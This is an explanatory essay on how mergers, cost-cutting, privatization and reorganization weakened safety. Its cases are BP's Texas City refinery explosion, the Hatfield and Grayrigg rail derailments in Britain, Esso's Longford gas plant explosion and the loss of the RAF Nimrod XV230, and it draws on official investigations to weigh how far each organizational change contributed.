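The Baker Panel counted nine plant managers at the refinery from 1997 on, five of them between 2001 and 2003. BP isn't responsible for all of this turnover, because the count begins before the merger. But two BP reorganizations added to it. They also moved the unit that later exploded to the chemicals business in 2001 and back to the refinery in 2004.

The best evidence of what this did to safety is a study that began before the explosion. In late 2004 the plant manager, Don Parus, hired a consultancy, the Telos Group, to study the refinery's safety culture. *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, reports that he wanted the "brutal facts" after a fatal accident that September. Telos surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. The workers ranked "making money" as management's first priority and "people"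 as its last. Telos also reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", strongest among the people who worked closest to the equipment.

The consultants blamed the difficulty of managing safety at Texas City on the merger, the rapid turnover of leaders that followed and the problems of governing the combined site. They had never seen so many changes of leadership in so short a time. Managers paid close attention to injuries and budgets because these counted for or against them while they were in the job. Neglected equipment was easier to tolerate, because repairs would come out of their own budgets while the equipment might fail on "someone else's watch".

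This was the consultants' opinion, and they had no figures from comparable refineries. But they gave it weeks before the accident, so it can't be hindsight. Telos also did better than the surveys of the Norwegian platform and the Dutch helicopter squadron, perhaps because it interviewed people at length and heard about specific hazards.

### What the bonuses rewarded

BP's bonus plan at the refinery gave cost measures 50% of the weight and safety 10%. In 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the injury rate, which left out deaths. Three workers died at the refinery in 2004, and BP raised the site's bonus scores anyway.

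The injury rate was about a third of the industry average, but the number of leaks and other releases from equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP tracked that number but did not use it to manage the refinery.

Until 2003 the bonus formula included a process safety measure, the share of safety actions that staff completed on time. The share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, after BP had dropped the measure. The process safety manager blamed the fall on the change in the formula. Shortages of staff and money could also have caused it, but the timing fits the manager's explanation.

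BP's own policy required managers to control the safety effects of organizational changes. At Texas City, managers discussed the reorganizations as they made them but generally skipped the formal review, and they did not review the budget cuts at all. The CSB thought the explosion would have been less likely if they had done these reviews, and it urged the government to require them. What happened to the two staffing reviews suggests that a review does little unless someone has the power to enforce it.

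### What BP inherited

In 2002 BP asked why the refinery was in such poor condition. Its analysts found that capital spending had fallen by 84% between 1992 and 2000, and fixed costs by 52% between 1992 and 1999. Amoco had owned the refinery for most of that time.

Amoco made roughly three-quarters of the cuts to Texas City's fixed costs between 1992 and 1999, and BP made the rest. If fixed costs were 100 in 1992, they were 48 in 1999. They fell 23% in 1999, so they were about 62 in 1998. Amoco's cuts therefore account for about 38 of the 52 points. This split is approximate because the figures come from separate BP documents.

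But Amoco spread its cuts over six years, averaging 7% to 8% a year, and BP cut about three times as fast. BP was also cutting at a refinery that had presumably already made its easiest savings. The refinery leader who refused raised this objection.

The blowdown drum had an even longer history. Amoco passed up several chances to connect it to a flare or replace it:

- In 1991 Amoco's planners proposed to get rid of all such stacks. A year later the company declined to set aside money for the work, because regulators seemed unlikely to require it.
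- In 1992 the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe. Amoco argued that the design met industry standards, and OSHA withdrew the citation in 1994.
- In 1993 Amoco rejected a $400 million project that would have replaced the stacks along with much of the refinery's sewer system.
- In 1997 the drum was badly corroded, and Amoco replaced it with a nearly identical one. Its own standard called for a flare after a major modification. BP managers later said that this had been a like-for-like replacement, but the standard contained no exemption for those.

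Going by the dates in the CSB's timeline, five of the eight serious releases from the drum between 1994 and 2004 happened under Amoco.

BP had its own chance to connect the older unit to a flare in 2002. Engineers designing a flare line for a new unit next door asked whether to make it large enough for the older unit too. Leaving the older unit out saved $150,000 by allowing a narrower pipe, and a refinery manager told them to "bank the savings". An environmental project that year also considered a flare for the older unit's drum, but as the project's expected cost rose from $6 million to $89 million, BP reduced its scope and canceled the work on that unit. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board later determined that a flare would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe.

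Most of the other failures on the day also have a part that predates the merger.

| What failed in March 2005 | Under Amoco | Under BP |
|---|---|---|
| Blowdown drum without a flare | Replaced with a similar drum in 1997 | Flare connection rejected in 2002 |
| Study of whether the relief system was large enough | Due from 1992, never finished | Delayed again by budget cuts |
| Tower level gauge | Settings from a data sheet last updated in about 1975 | Known to be faulty, not repaired before startup |
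| Trailers near the unit | Siting guide underestimated deaths from a blast | Same guide kept; trailers 121 feet from the drum |
| Control-board staffing | Consultants priced headcount cuts of 18% to 31% in 1994 | Two jobs combined into one in 1999 |
| Operator training | 28 trainers in 1998 | Eight trainers by 2004 |

### Would it have happened without the merger?

Even without the merger, Amoco might well have kept the drum. Its process safety group was at full strength in 1997, when the refinery broke the group's standard, and the CSB found no evidence that anyone had asked for an exemption. The group could not enforce its standard then, and might not have done so in 2002 either. Amoco also wanted to make cuts. In 1994 it hired consultants, who calculated how much it could save by matching the leanest refineries in the industry, whose crews were large enough for normal operations but had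 nobody to spare for emergencies. Two years later, workers told an Amoco staffing review that they feared they could not handle an upset with minimum crews.

A comparison of BP's five US refineries gives weak evidence that takeovers were not the main cause of their problems. EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* (2007) reports that the Baker Panel found a lack of trust at Texas City, at Whiting in Indiana and at Toledo in Ohio. Texas City and Whiting had come from Amoco, but BP had owned Toledo before the merger. The other two refineries, in California and Washington State, were not on the list, although BP had acquired them with another oil company, ARCO, in 2000. If takeovers were the main cause, Toledo should have done better than those two. The evidence is weak because there are only five refineries and the panel found process safety leadership lacking at all of them.

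Whiting is the closest thing to a second test, since it went through the same merger and lost the same central group. It had no disaster in those years, but it narrowly avoided one in December 2005, when a failed level gauge caused a tower to overfill during a startup and flames shot out of two furnaces.

The merger probably made an explosion more likely at a refinery that was already dangerous. The drum, the gauge settings and the siting guide came from Amoco. The use of a single control-board operator and most of the loss of trainers came after the merger, and both affected what happened in the control room on the morning of the explosion. The loss of the central process safety group is harder to connect to any one failure. Its effect is clearer in how BP handled the many warnings it received in the six years it owned the refinery before the explosion.

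### Grangemouth

BP's refinery at Grangemouth, Scotland, had a large fire and two other serious accidents in 2000. That October, the chief executive promised in the company magazine that BP would learn from them.

Britain's HSE investigated and reported in 2003 that managers had put too much emphasis on short-term costs, and that BP's decentralized structure had prevented a consistent strategy for preventing major accidents. It also found that managers had failed to "detect and intervene early enough on deteriorating performance". The U.S. Chemical Safety Board quoted that passage to BP in August 2005.

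Three of BP's process safety engineers also wrote in a 2004 article that the company had unofficially sacrificed safety to cost reductions, and that cost pressure had kept staff from asking the right questions until "eventually staff stopped asking". They recommended measuring process safety separately from injuries.

One of the three was the process safety manager at Texas City, so the refinery employed someone who had studied the earlier accidents and written down their lessons. In August 2004 this manager told the plant's leaders that Texas City accounted for more than 90% of the process safety losses in BP's refining that year, some $136 million. A month later, a presentation to BP's refining leaders classed the refinery as high risk. The warnings reached people who could have acted, but the process safety staff could only inform them and had no control over the budget.

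Grangemouth had not changed hands, and its problems look much like those at Texas City. This suggests that BP's way of running refineries was dangerous with or without a merger. However, the Grangemouth accidents happened a year after BP told all its business units to cut costs by 25%, so the merger may have caused some of the pressure there too.

### The warnings at Texas City

In 2002 a new site director found the refinery's infrastructure and equipment "in complete decline". He ordered a study, which counted more than 80 releases of flammable material in two years and recommended spending another $235 million on maintenance. That October, BP's head of refining declared a financial "crisis mode", and the manager of the part of the refinery that later exploded told his supervisors to cut spending, including on all new training courses.

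BP increased maintenance spending by 33% in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. The planned improvements were mostly to storage tanks, docks and utilities, while the four major accidents of 2004 and 2005 that involved worn or faulty equipment all happened in the process units.

The refinery also had to compete for money within a large company. In 2003 a BP team calculated that Texas City earned 10% of the company's refining profits but used 18% of the capital that refining spent on environmental and safety compliance. BP's strategy was to limit capital for refining in general because refining profits were volatile. In 2004 the refinery adopted a goal of cutting maintenance spending by 25%, because an industry benchmark showed that it spent more than its peers. The same benchmark ranked it 79th of 82 American refineries for the share of time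 its equipment was available to run, so it probably needed more maintenance than its peers.

Late in 2004, BP's refining leaders told Texas City to cut its 2005 budget by another 25%. The plant manager argued that the cut was too deep and got less than half of it restored. The refinery had just earned more than $1 billion, more than any other BP refinery. On March 15, 2005, eight days before the explosion, the refinery's safety plan for the year listed as a key risk that someone would be killed there in the next 12 to 18 months.

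BP's executives had considered intervening, but the company's head of safety for refining said they held back because the injury rate had improved. Site managers made a similar mistake in responding to the three accidents of 2004. They ran campaigns to make workers follow the rules and disciplined them more, although two of the accidents had resulted from equipment and process safety failures.

### What BP changed afterwards

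BP cooperated with the investigation and published its own report in December 2005. It adopted a policy that moved trailers away from hazardous areas, and it promised to remove all 17 blowdown stacks that released flammable material into the air at its five US refineries. OSHA fined BP $21 million, the largest fine it had ever issued, for more than 300 violations at Texas City. It also required BP to hire an outside expert to audit process safety.

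The Baker Panel made ten recommendations, including an independent monitor who would report to BP's directors for five years, according to CBS News. Process Engineering's *BP to act on damning Texas City report* (2007), published two days after the panel's report, said that BP would carry out the recommendations, according to the company. The CSB also asked BP to appoint a director with experience of refineries and process safety, and to have senior executives use process safety indicators alongside the injury rate.

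Early evidence on BP's reforms was mixed. Within months of the explosion, Texas City had two more serious accidents, one causing $30 million in damage, and in July 2006 a motorized lift accident killed a worker there. BP had barely begun its reforms, so it was too early to judge them by these accidents. By January 2007, according to EHS Today, the Baker Panel saw safety culture improving at Texas City and Whiting, though BP was under intense public scrutiny at the time.

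Some of the changes spread through the industry. In a later digest of the case, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board credited chemical companies and refiners with better rules on trailers, safer alternatives to open stacks, and new standards for process safety indicators and worker fatigue.

In 2022 an overflowing vessel caused a fire that killed people at the Toledo refinery, which BP was then running in a joint venture with Husky. A single fire 17 years after Texas City can't show that the reforms failed, but an overflow had again caused deaths at a BP refinery, and this refinery had never belonged to Amoco. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked the industry's trade association for guidance on how to keep vessels from overflowing. It made no recommendations to BP, which had stopped operating the refinery by the time the report came out.

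## How privatization and relocation cut engineers off from the equipment

Railtrack took over Britain's railway tracks in 1994 and was legally responsible for their safety. Unlike BP, which employed people at Texas City who knew how dangerous the refinery was, Railtrack employed few people who could judge the condition of its tracks. It relied on reports from the contractors who inspected and repaired the rails. On October 17, 2000, a rail broke under an express train near Hatfield, north of London. Four people died and more than 70 were injured.

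### How the government divided British Rail

State-owned British Rail had run both the tracks and the trains. Between 1994 and 1997 the government split it into almost a hundred pieces and sold them, according to Access Magazine. Three companies owned the passenger trains and leased them to 25 operators, which paid Railtrack to use the tracks. British Rail's engineering and maintenance divisions became 13 companies, which worked for Railtrack under contract.

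According to Merkert's *The Restructuring and Future of the British Rail System* (2005), Railtrack's own staff ran the signals and controlled traffic but did no engineering work. The government sold the company to investors in 1996. Nobody knew exactly what condition the tracks were in, and a large amount of track laid in the 1970s was due for replacement.

Under British Rail, an engineer with a question about a cracked rail could ask the Railway Technical Centre, whose specialists had studied this type of cracking in the 1970s. When the needs of trains and tracks conflicted, engineers from both sides met to find what Roger Kemp's *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash* calls the "least bad compromise". The new commercial contracts ended those meetings, and no single person or organization was accountable for the safety of the whole railway. Kemp had been engineering director of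 the company that built the Hatfield train's locomotive, so he has some reason to blame the industry's structure instead of the train.

Smith (2002) argues in *The UK Rail Industry 1993-2000* that business and financial priorities had been displacing British Rail's engineering ethos since the early 1970s, long before the sale.

### What the contracts rewarded

About 91% of what the train operators paid Railtrack was a fixed charge, and Railtrack had to compensate them for delays it caused. A speed limit over a cracked rail therefore cost Railtrack money immediately, while leaving the rail alone cost nothing unless it broke.

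The rail industry used 1,900 checkpoints and 204 standard causes to decide who should pay for each delay. Railtrack employed 50 people to do this work in its Southern region alone, but it had no catalog of the equipment it owned.

The contracts also limited what Railtrack knew. The Health and Safety Commission's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* (2002) called for Railtrack to start installing systems that would provide basic information, such as the number of track defects, and preserve the records when a contractor changed. The investigators also wanted Railtrack to be able to send contractors urgent safety information without first going through a lengthy contract amendment, and asked it to check its contracts for any remaining "perverse incentive" that might harm maintenance.

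Railtrack could audit its contractors, but some of its auditors did not understand the work. In a passage Kemp quotes from the rail regulator's final report on Hatfield, published in July 2006, a compliance and engineering manager said he could not follow discussions of track work because they were too technical. The zone's quality standards manager, whose job description required excellent knowledge of railway engineering safety, told the investigators, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety".

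The National Audit Office's *Ensuring that Railtrack maintain and renew the railway network* found that the rail regulator, too, had incomplete information about the condition of the tracks and could not easily tell whether Railtrack was doing enough work on them. Yet passenger delays caused by maintenance and renewal problems had fallen by 26% since 1995–96. Like the improvement in BP's injury rate, this fall did not indicate whether a major accident was becoming more likely.

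### How a rail cracks

The Hatfield rail failed from rolling contact fatigue. Each steel wheel presses on a small patch of the rail and drags on it when the train accelerates, brakes or takes a curve. After enough wheels have passed, fine cracks form. Engineers call this gauge corner cracking when the cracks appear on the upper inside edge of the rail, as they did at Hatfield.

Heat treatment leaves the outer layer of a rail in compression and the core in tension. A crack grows slowly through the outer layer because the compression holds it closed. When the crack reaches the core, it changes direction and grows much faster, until the rail breaks. A rail can therefore have visible cracks for a long time and then become dangerous quickly.

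British Rail had unintentionally made such cracks more likely. The suspensions on its newer coaches were more than twice as stiff when the wheels turned into a curve, which increased the drag on the rail. The new locomotive could pull more than twice as hard as each power car on the older trains. Kemp points out that no single change was large enough to prompt a fresh safety analysis, and that British Rail never mentioned this kind of fatigue when it specified its trains.

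Grease between the wheel flange and the rail reduces wear on curves, but after privatization split the railway, it was unclear whether the train operator or the track owner had to maintain the equipment that applied it. After the accident, investigators learned that much of this equipment was not working.

### The decisions before the derailment

David Ventry, Railtrack's head of track and its most senior track engineer, warned his colleagues about the rails well over a year before the accident. The number of broken rails had risen from 755 in 1997–98 to 937 in 1998–99. Morse, in *The importance of Corporate Memory in accident investigation*, quotes Ventry, who blamed the rise on poor maintenance and reported "widespread noncompliance" with maintenance standards. He thought the balance between commerce and safety had tipped "overwhelmingly towards the commercial".

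In the same period, Railtrack was pursuing Project Destiny, a strategy of replacing equipment only when necessary instead of at fixed intervals. This can save money without adding danger if the owner knows the condition of its equipment very well, but Railtrack had no database that could have provided this information. A company that replaces rails on a schedule can manage with poorer records, because scheduled replacement removes many weak rails that nobody has noticed.

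According to Bradley's *Railtrack errors to the Network Rail era*, somebody found defects in the rail at Hatfield in November 1999, 11 months before the accident. The rail was due for replacement, but nobody slowed the trains in the meantime. In December a letter warned that Railtrack's specification did not guard adequately against this type of fatigue. New rails arrived in April 2000, but according to the North Mymms History Project (2023), a local history site, they were still lying beside the track when the old one broke.

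Balfour Beatty, the contractor responsible for this stretch, was also struggling. Morse records a complaint that the company was putting too few resources into its contracted work. Kemp believes the track needed far more maintenance than the government had expected at privatization or Railtrack had budgeted for in the contract.

An ultrasonic test in September 2000 could have shown how urgent the problem was. These tests send sound into the rail and detect the echo from the bottom, but severe cracks near the surface can block the signal and hide deeper ones. Morse records that the signal from the bottom was lost completely and that the rail was "untestable". Because the test could not show that the rail was sound, the safe response would have been to slow the trains until the rail could be replaced.

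The following month, the 12:10 train from London to Leeds reached the curve at 115 miles per hour, the normal speed for that stretch. The rail broke into about 300 pieces. Most of the train derailed, and the buffet car, where all four victims were, hit the supports of the overhead power line.

The investigators concluded in 2002 that the rail should have been replaced or the trains slowed, because staff already knew it was in poor condition. They also asked Railtrack to specify who was responsible for imposing speed limits over badly worn track and to give maintenance crews enough time on the line. The 2006 report attributed the accident to Balfour Beatty's poor management of inspection and maintenance and Railtrack's poor management of Balfour Beatty.

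Balfour Beatty, the contractor, pleaded guilty to safety offenses, and a court convicted Network Rail, Railtrack's successor. Balfour Beatty's £10 million fine was cut to £7.5 million on appeal, and Network Rail paid £3.5 million. Prosecutors also accused managers of manslaughter. According to The Independent, they alleged that a senior Balfour Beatty engineer had ignored recommendations issued after a similar rail break a year earlier. The judge dismissed all the manslaughter charges.

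People in both companies knew that this rail was defective, and Railtrack's head of track knew that maintenance was poor across the network. But the people who had these warnings could not get the rail replaced, and some of those who were supposed to check the work could not tell how serious the warnings were.

### Why Railtrack slowed trains across the network

After the crash, Railtrack did not know how many other rails were close to breaking. Detailed inspections then found far more fatigue sites than the records showed, according to Hazell in the magazine Rail Engineer. Access Magazine reports that Railtrack imposed a 20 mph limit at 1,286 sites with signs of cracking. The final investigation report gives a figure of more than 1,800 emergency speed restrictions.

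Most of those rails were probably not about to cause a disaster. Britain had more than 900 broken rails in 1998–99, and few broken rails lead to deaths. A company with good records and experienced engineers could have slowed trains at the worst sites first and monitored the others. Railtrack instead had to treat many moderately cracked rails as if they were as bad as the one at Hatfield. A column in Passenger Transport (2025) blames a director who was new to the railways and hardly consulted experienced managers.

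Railtrack could have counted its cracked rails without waiting for more research, but better records would not have solved everything, because the science was incomplete. Days after the crash, the safety regulator said this form of fatigue was "yet to be fully understood", according to The Independent's *Experts say they don't understand cause of accident*. The earlier research at the Railway Technical Centre had not fully explained it either, and in 2002 the investigators were still asking for work on how to predict when a crack would turn downward.

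The speed limits disrupted trains for more than a year. Compensation and other costs of the accident came to £733 million, which by Morse's figures turned a profit of £199 million into a loss of £534 million. Railtrack was already deep in debt, and in October 2001 the government put it into insolvency. Network Rail, a company that pays no dividends, took over the tracks a year later.

In April 2001, the rail regulator changed Railtrack's license to require a register of its assets. According to Hansard (2004), the record of Parliament, Network Rail expected to have largely met the requirement by autumn 2005. By then, 11 years would have passed since the tracks left British Rail.

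### How much of this was due to privatization?

Morse's figures suggest the rails were not unusually bad when Railtrack first managed them. Britain averaged about 750 broken rails a year between 1970 and 2010, so the 755 in 1997–98 were typical. The next year there were 937, about a quarter above average, which supports Ventry's concern about maintenance.

There were fewer accidents and derailments in total under Railtrack than under British Rail, according to Access Magazine, and the transport researcher Andrew Evans found that accidents did not rise after privatization. Kemp also thinks British Rail had never managed the contact between wheel and rail particularly well.

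An industry can sometimes be split up safely. Kemp acknowledges that aviation has a very good safety record even though separate organizations run the airlines, airports and air traffic control. Merkert judged that the British rail reforms had worked comparatively well before Hatfield, and blamed poor implementation for the problems, particularly with Railtrack.

But a lower accident total doesn't show that Railtrack managed this hazard well. Although privatization did not create the cracks, it removed most engineers from the company that had to decide what to do about them, and it made that company pay when trains ran late. Kemp complains that the 250-page final report hardly mentions how the railway came to depend so heavily on inspection and maintenance. He thinks governments should investigate who will take over each safety responsibility before they restructure an industry.

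### Bringing maintenance back in-house

According to the trade magazine Building, a parliamentary committee called Railtrack's management of its contractors a "woeful" failure and urged the company to employ the track workers itself. Railtrack did not do so. In October 2003 Network Rail announced that it would end all the maintenance contracts, which seven companies held across 20 areas.

Network Rail took maintenance in-house partly for safety, but it also expected more consistent standards and faster savings. Its deputy chief executive told Hope, a railway journalist, that employing the workers directly would cut costs by around 30%. By July 2004, some 16,000 maintenance staff and almost 600 depots had moved to the company, according to Network Rail's *Delays tumble as maintenance and operations are unified after almost 10 years* (2004).

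The early results were good but hard to interpret. In March 2004, Network Rail (2004) reported 41% fewer delays around Reading and 19% fewer in the Wessex area, two of the first places to make the change. But delays across the network had fallen 21% over the previous five months, when most areas still used contractors. If the periods are comparable, Wessex did no better than the railway as a whole.

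Measures of track condition also improved. The Office of Rail Regulation's *Annual assessment of Network Rail 2004-05* (2005) found fewer infrastructure incidents and failures in the year Network Rail completed the transfer. Broken rails later fell to about 150 a year between 2010 and 2020, a fifth of the earlier average.

Network Rail was also spending much more money, though. Kemp describes it replacing and grinding more rail than British Rail or Railtrack had, supported by a 200% increase in subsidy. Grinding removes small cracks before they grow, and new rails start with none. The company did not keep contractors in some areas long enough to test how much of the improvement came from employing workers directly.

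The cost evidence has a similar problem. Rail UK reports the regulator's assessment that Network Rail made efficiency savings of 27% in the five years to 2008–09, close to the promised 30%. But that figure covers the whole company, not just maintenance, and the National Audit Office thought poor cost information had made the savings hard to assess.

The change also did not prevent another fatal derailment. In February 2007 a train derailed at Grayrigg in northwest England because parts of a set of points, the movable rails that direct a train from one track to another, were loose, broken or missing. One passenger died. The judge's sentencing remarks, *Office of Rail Regulation v Network Rail Infrastructure plc* (Swift, 2012), describe failures by a company that by then employed its own maintenance workers.

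Staff had found loose nuts and bolts at the points almost seven weeks before the accident and tightened them with an ordinary spanner. The company's rules required an investigation into why they had come loose but did not say who should do it, and nobody did. Staff then missed an inspection due five days before the derailment, and nobody noticed because the records were poor. Many inspectors and even supervisors had not learned the current procedures. A timetable change had also moved inspections to Sunday mornings, when inspectors might have less than three hours of daylight in winter.

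Network Rail had been warned about these weaknesses. In 2002, when contractors still maintained the tracks, seven people died in a derailment at Potters Bar. There too, inspectors lacked training and loose parts caused a set of points to fail. After Grayrigg, inspectors checked 700 other sets of points and found loose bolts in 13% of them.

Network Rail stopped using contractors to inspect its tracks and employed the inspectors itself. This change did not ensure that the inspectors were trained or had enough time, or that anyone checked whether they had done the inspections.

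### Longford

A company can also separate its engineers from its equipment without selling anything. In 1992 Esso moved the engineers at its Longford gas plant in Victoria, Australia, to Melbourne, more than 100 miles away. The engineers still worked for Esso, and the plant's operators could telephone them for help.

On September 25, 1998, pumps that circulated warm oil through part of the plant stopped. Without the oil, a heat exchanger cooled to far below freezing, and its steel became brittle. Frost formed on equipment that should have been too hot to touch. When the operators got the warm oil flowing again hours later, the sudden heat cracked the exchanger, and the escaping gas caught fire and exploded. Two workers died and eight were injured, and much of Victoria had no gas for about two weeks.

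A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, found in 1999 that neither the operators nor their supervisors had understood the danger of letting the exchanger get so cold and then warming it. It blamed Esso for training them inadequately and not giving them a procedure for handling a loss of oil flow. Esso had planned a systematic study of hazards in this part of the plant but never carried it out. The Commission also found that moving the engineers had reduced the quality of supervision at Longford.

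Esso argued that it had trained the operators properly and that they had failed to apply what they knew. It put much of the blame on one control-room operator. The Commission rejected this account. Esso's training had checked whether operators could give the right answers, but not whether they understood them. In 2001 a court in Victoria convicted the company of safety offenses and fined it A$2 million. The judge held Esso responsible, not its workers.

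The operators made mistakes that day, as Esso said, but their supervisors also misjudged the danger. When a whole shift makes the same mistake, its training is a more likely cause than one person's carelessness.

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who gave evidence to the Commission, examined the engineers' move in *Lessons from Longford* (2000). Engineers who work at a plant walk around it and talk to the operators, so they can notice problems nobody has asked them about. After the move, operators had to recognize a problem before they could ask for help. People who did not know that cold steel could shatter had little reason to call the engineers in Melbourne about frost. The plant had had another episode of unusual cold about a month before the accident, and nobody had reported it as a safety incident. Hopkins thought the reporting system had focused on injuries, and Esso, like BP, had a good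 injury record.

It is less certain that the engineers would have prevented the explosion if they had stayed. The accident happened six years after the move, and Esso had not studied the hazards of this part of the plant while the engineers still worked there. But an engineer on site that morning would have had several hours to see the frost and ask what had caused it.

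## How repeated reorganization blurred responsibility for the Nimrod aircraft

Esso moved its engineers away from Longford once, but Britain's Ministry of Defence repeatedly reorganized the people who kept its aircraft safe. These reorganizations took place between 1998 and 2006, while some of the aircraft were flying in two wars. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, serial number XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard.

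The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialized in aviation, to investigate the accident. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009) he concluded that a competent study of the aircraft's hazards would have prevented it. The ministry had commissioned a hazard study, but the study failed, and Haddon-Cave thought that years of cuts and reorganization were a significant part of the reason.

### A fire that began with the design

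XV230 had just refueled from a tanker aircraft. Some of the fuel probably overflowed and collected in a bay in the lower fuselage, where it touched an exposed part of a duct at about 400 degrees. According to SPE, an engineers' society, the duct carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could restart engines in flight. The crew could not reach the bay, and it had no automatic fire suppression.

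The manufacturers had introduced the danger in three stages. They fitted the original duct in about 1969, added a cooling unit with its own hot duct in about 1979, and installed permanent air-to-air refueling equipment in about 1989. The hazard was therefore complete about nine years before the reorganizations began.

### When one engineer was in charge

In the 1990s the RAF's Chief Engineer was responsible for the airworthiness (fitness to fly safely) of all its aircraft. The Review's chapter on the reorganizations, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes how this worked. Five officers audited the groups that managed each aircraft full-time. The Chief Engineer also held regular reviews at which senior officers had to justify the airworthiness of their aircraft and answer his questions. "You knew you had to be on top of your airworthiness game," one former official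 recalled. If a manager was not an engineer, the people directly above and below had to be engineers.

In July 1998 an airworthiness review team reported that the Nimrod force already had too few people, that their experience was declining, and that they were trying to do as much as before with fewer working aircraft. The warning was dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

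### The merger and the 20% target

In its 1998 Strategic Defence Review, the government planned to modernize the armed forces and fund part of the work through savings. In April 2000 the ministry merged the logistics commands of the army, navy and air force into the Defence Logistics Organisation, which had 43,000 staff. The merger made sense because the three services increasingly fought together but had kept separate stores and supply chains.

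The ministry also abolished the post of Chief Engineer that year. The formal reviews stopped, and full airworthiness audits did not properly resume until late 2005. Responsibility for airworthiness passed to the head of the new organization, General Sir Sam Cowan, who had many other duties.

Cowan set a target of cutting the cost of the organization's work by 20% in about five years. Asked where the figure came from, he said, "It comes entirely from me," and added that it could have been 15% or 25%. He did not assess what the program as a whole might do to safety. The target came on top of a 3% cut in the defence budget over three years and assumed efficiency savings of 3% a year. The ministry deducted the planned savings from budgets in advance, so a team that failed to find them ran short of money.

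By mid-2002 the organization had more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives but had reduced costs by only 5.6%. Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger took over that September, with one war under way in Afghanistan and another about to start in Iraq. He sped up the cuts to catch up with the target. The ministry also accepted advice from the management consultancy McKinsey to cut the organization's staff by 20% to 40%. None of the 12 main risks listed in the 2003 business plan concerned safety or airworthiness. Since 2000, British nuclear sites had been required to assess the safety effects of reorganizations, but the military did not adopt a similar rule until 2006.

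### The project team

McKinsey had also recommended organizing the work by project instead of by function. The ministry created about 100 project teams, each managing a type of equipment throughout its life. It removed layers of management above the teams so that their leaders could make their own decisions. A senior official told Haddon-Cave that "Project Engineers were lonely".

Group Captain George Baber, the leader of the Nimrod team, was responsible for engineering, spare parts, staff, contracts and budget as well as the aircraft's airworthiness. He was a qualified aeronautical engineer and chose to act as his own project engineer, as the rules allowed. He was therefore under pressure to deliver on time and within budget while also being the person who was supposed to object if that pressure threatened safety.

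Baber had few people above him who could have noticed a mistake. The director who delegated airworthiness authority to him oversaw about 25 teams. His immediate managers were a navigator, then a supply officer, then a pilot, and he did not report to an engineer until 2005. The Chief Engineer's old rule would have put an engineer in the post above at least one of those managers. In the director's November 2003 letter setting out Baber's responsibilities, airworthiness came in the last of the 31 paragraphs.

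The team also had less and less time for safety work. Baber had to find savings, carry out the change program, move more support work to contractors and keep the Nimrods flying over Afghanistan and Iraq. The aircraft were about 30 years old and had to stay in service longer than planned because their replacement was late. Baber's head of air vehicle was busy negotiating support contracts, and the study of the aircraft's hazards fell largely to a relatively junior safety manager.

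Other mergers took away specialist help. In 2002 the ministry merged the RAF's flight safety inspectorate into a joint center that could audit command headquarters but not individual bases. In 2004 it combined technical support for land, sea and air, which made it harder for the aircraft teams to analyze their maintenance records. By January 2005 the joint center was describing the airworthiness system as "confusing and seemingly dysfunctional".

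### An adviser becomes a contractor

According to the *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-Fourth Report*, the government decided in 1998 to part-privatize a research agency that gave the ministry independent advice on military equipment, because the defence research budget had fallen by 40% in real terms since 1992. The ministry split the agency in July 2001. RUSI's *The Privatization of Qinetiq* reports that about three-quarters of the staff went to a new company, QinetiQ, and the rest stayed in the ministry.

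It was never clear exactly what QinetiQ had been hired to check on the Nimrod. In June 2003 Baber signed a report stating that QinetiQ was the project's "Independent Safety Assessor". Haddon-Cave later found that the team had never properly appointed an independent safety adviser, and that QinetiQ had never clarified its role. Consultants had warned the ministry in December 2002 that its staff variously took the "A" in "ISA" to mean adviser, assessor, assurer or auditor.

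Privatization may have made the confusion more likely, but Haddon-Cave's criticisms of QinetiQ concern careless work, which a government laboratory could also have done.

### How the safety case failed

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The ministry required one for every military aircraft from September 2002. BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's manufacturers, had started work on the Nimrod's safety case in 2001. BAE was to identify and assess the hazards, the project team was to deal with any that remained, and QinetiQ was to advise. The work cost about £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

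Much of the work on the Nimrod safety case consisted of finding old design documents. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that Haddon-Cave called this an "archaeological" exercise, done in place of fresh analysis. The people who flew and repaired the aircraft at RAF Kinloss, its base in Scotland, took no part. According to Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, very few of them even knew the safety case existed.

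When BAE handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". For many of the hazards, it had only recommended further work. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct, was both open and unclassified. The Review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, accuses BAE of deliberately not telling its customer how much it had left undone.

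The project team took the handover to mean that BAE had finished the job, and signed it off without reading the reports carefully. The team could also take comfort from QinetiQ's approval. But QinetiQ had sent someone poorly briefed to the crucial meeting and signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. Each organization relied on work that another had not done, and all of them assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years must be safe.

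The team still had to deal with the open hazards, which gave it another chance to catch the mistake, but it classed H73 as "tolerable". According to Army Technology, Baber later told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable" and that a higher grade would have led to further action. In November 2004 a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

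Auditors did not catch the problem either. In February 2004 they called the team's safety management system "comprehensive and robust", and in September 2005 other auditors praised its management of the hazard log. Haddon-Cave found that audits of the project teams in those years tended to focus on procedure. *DesCert* (2022), a report on designing systems for certification, argues that the Nimrod safety case drew attention away from the simple requirement that fuel and a source of ignition should never meet outside the engine.

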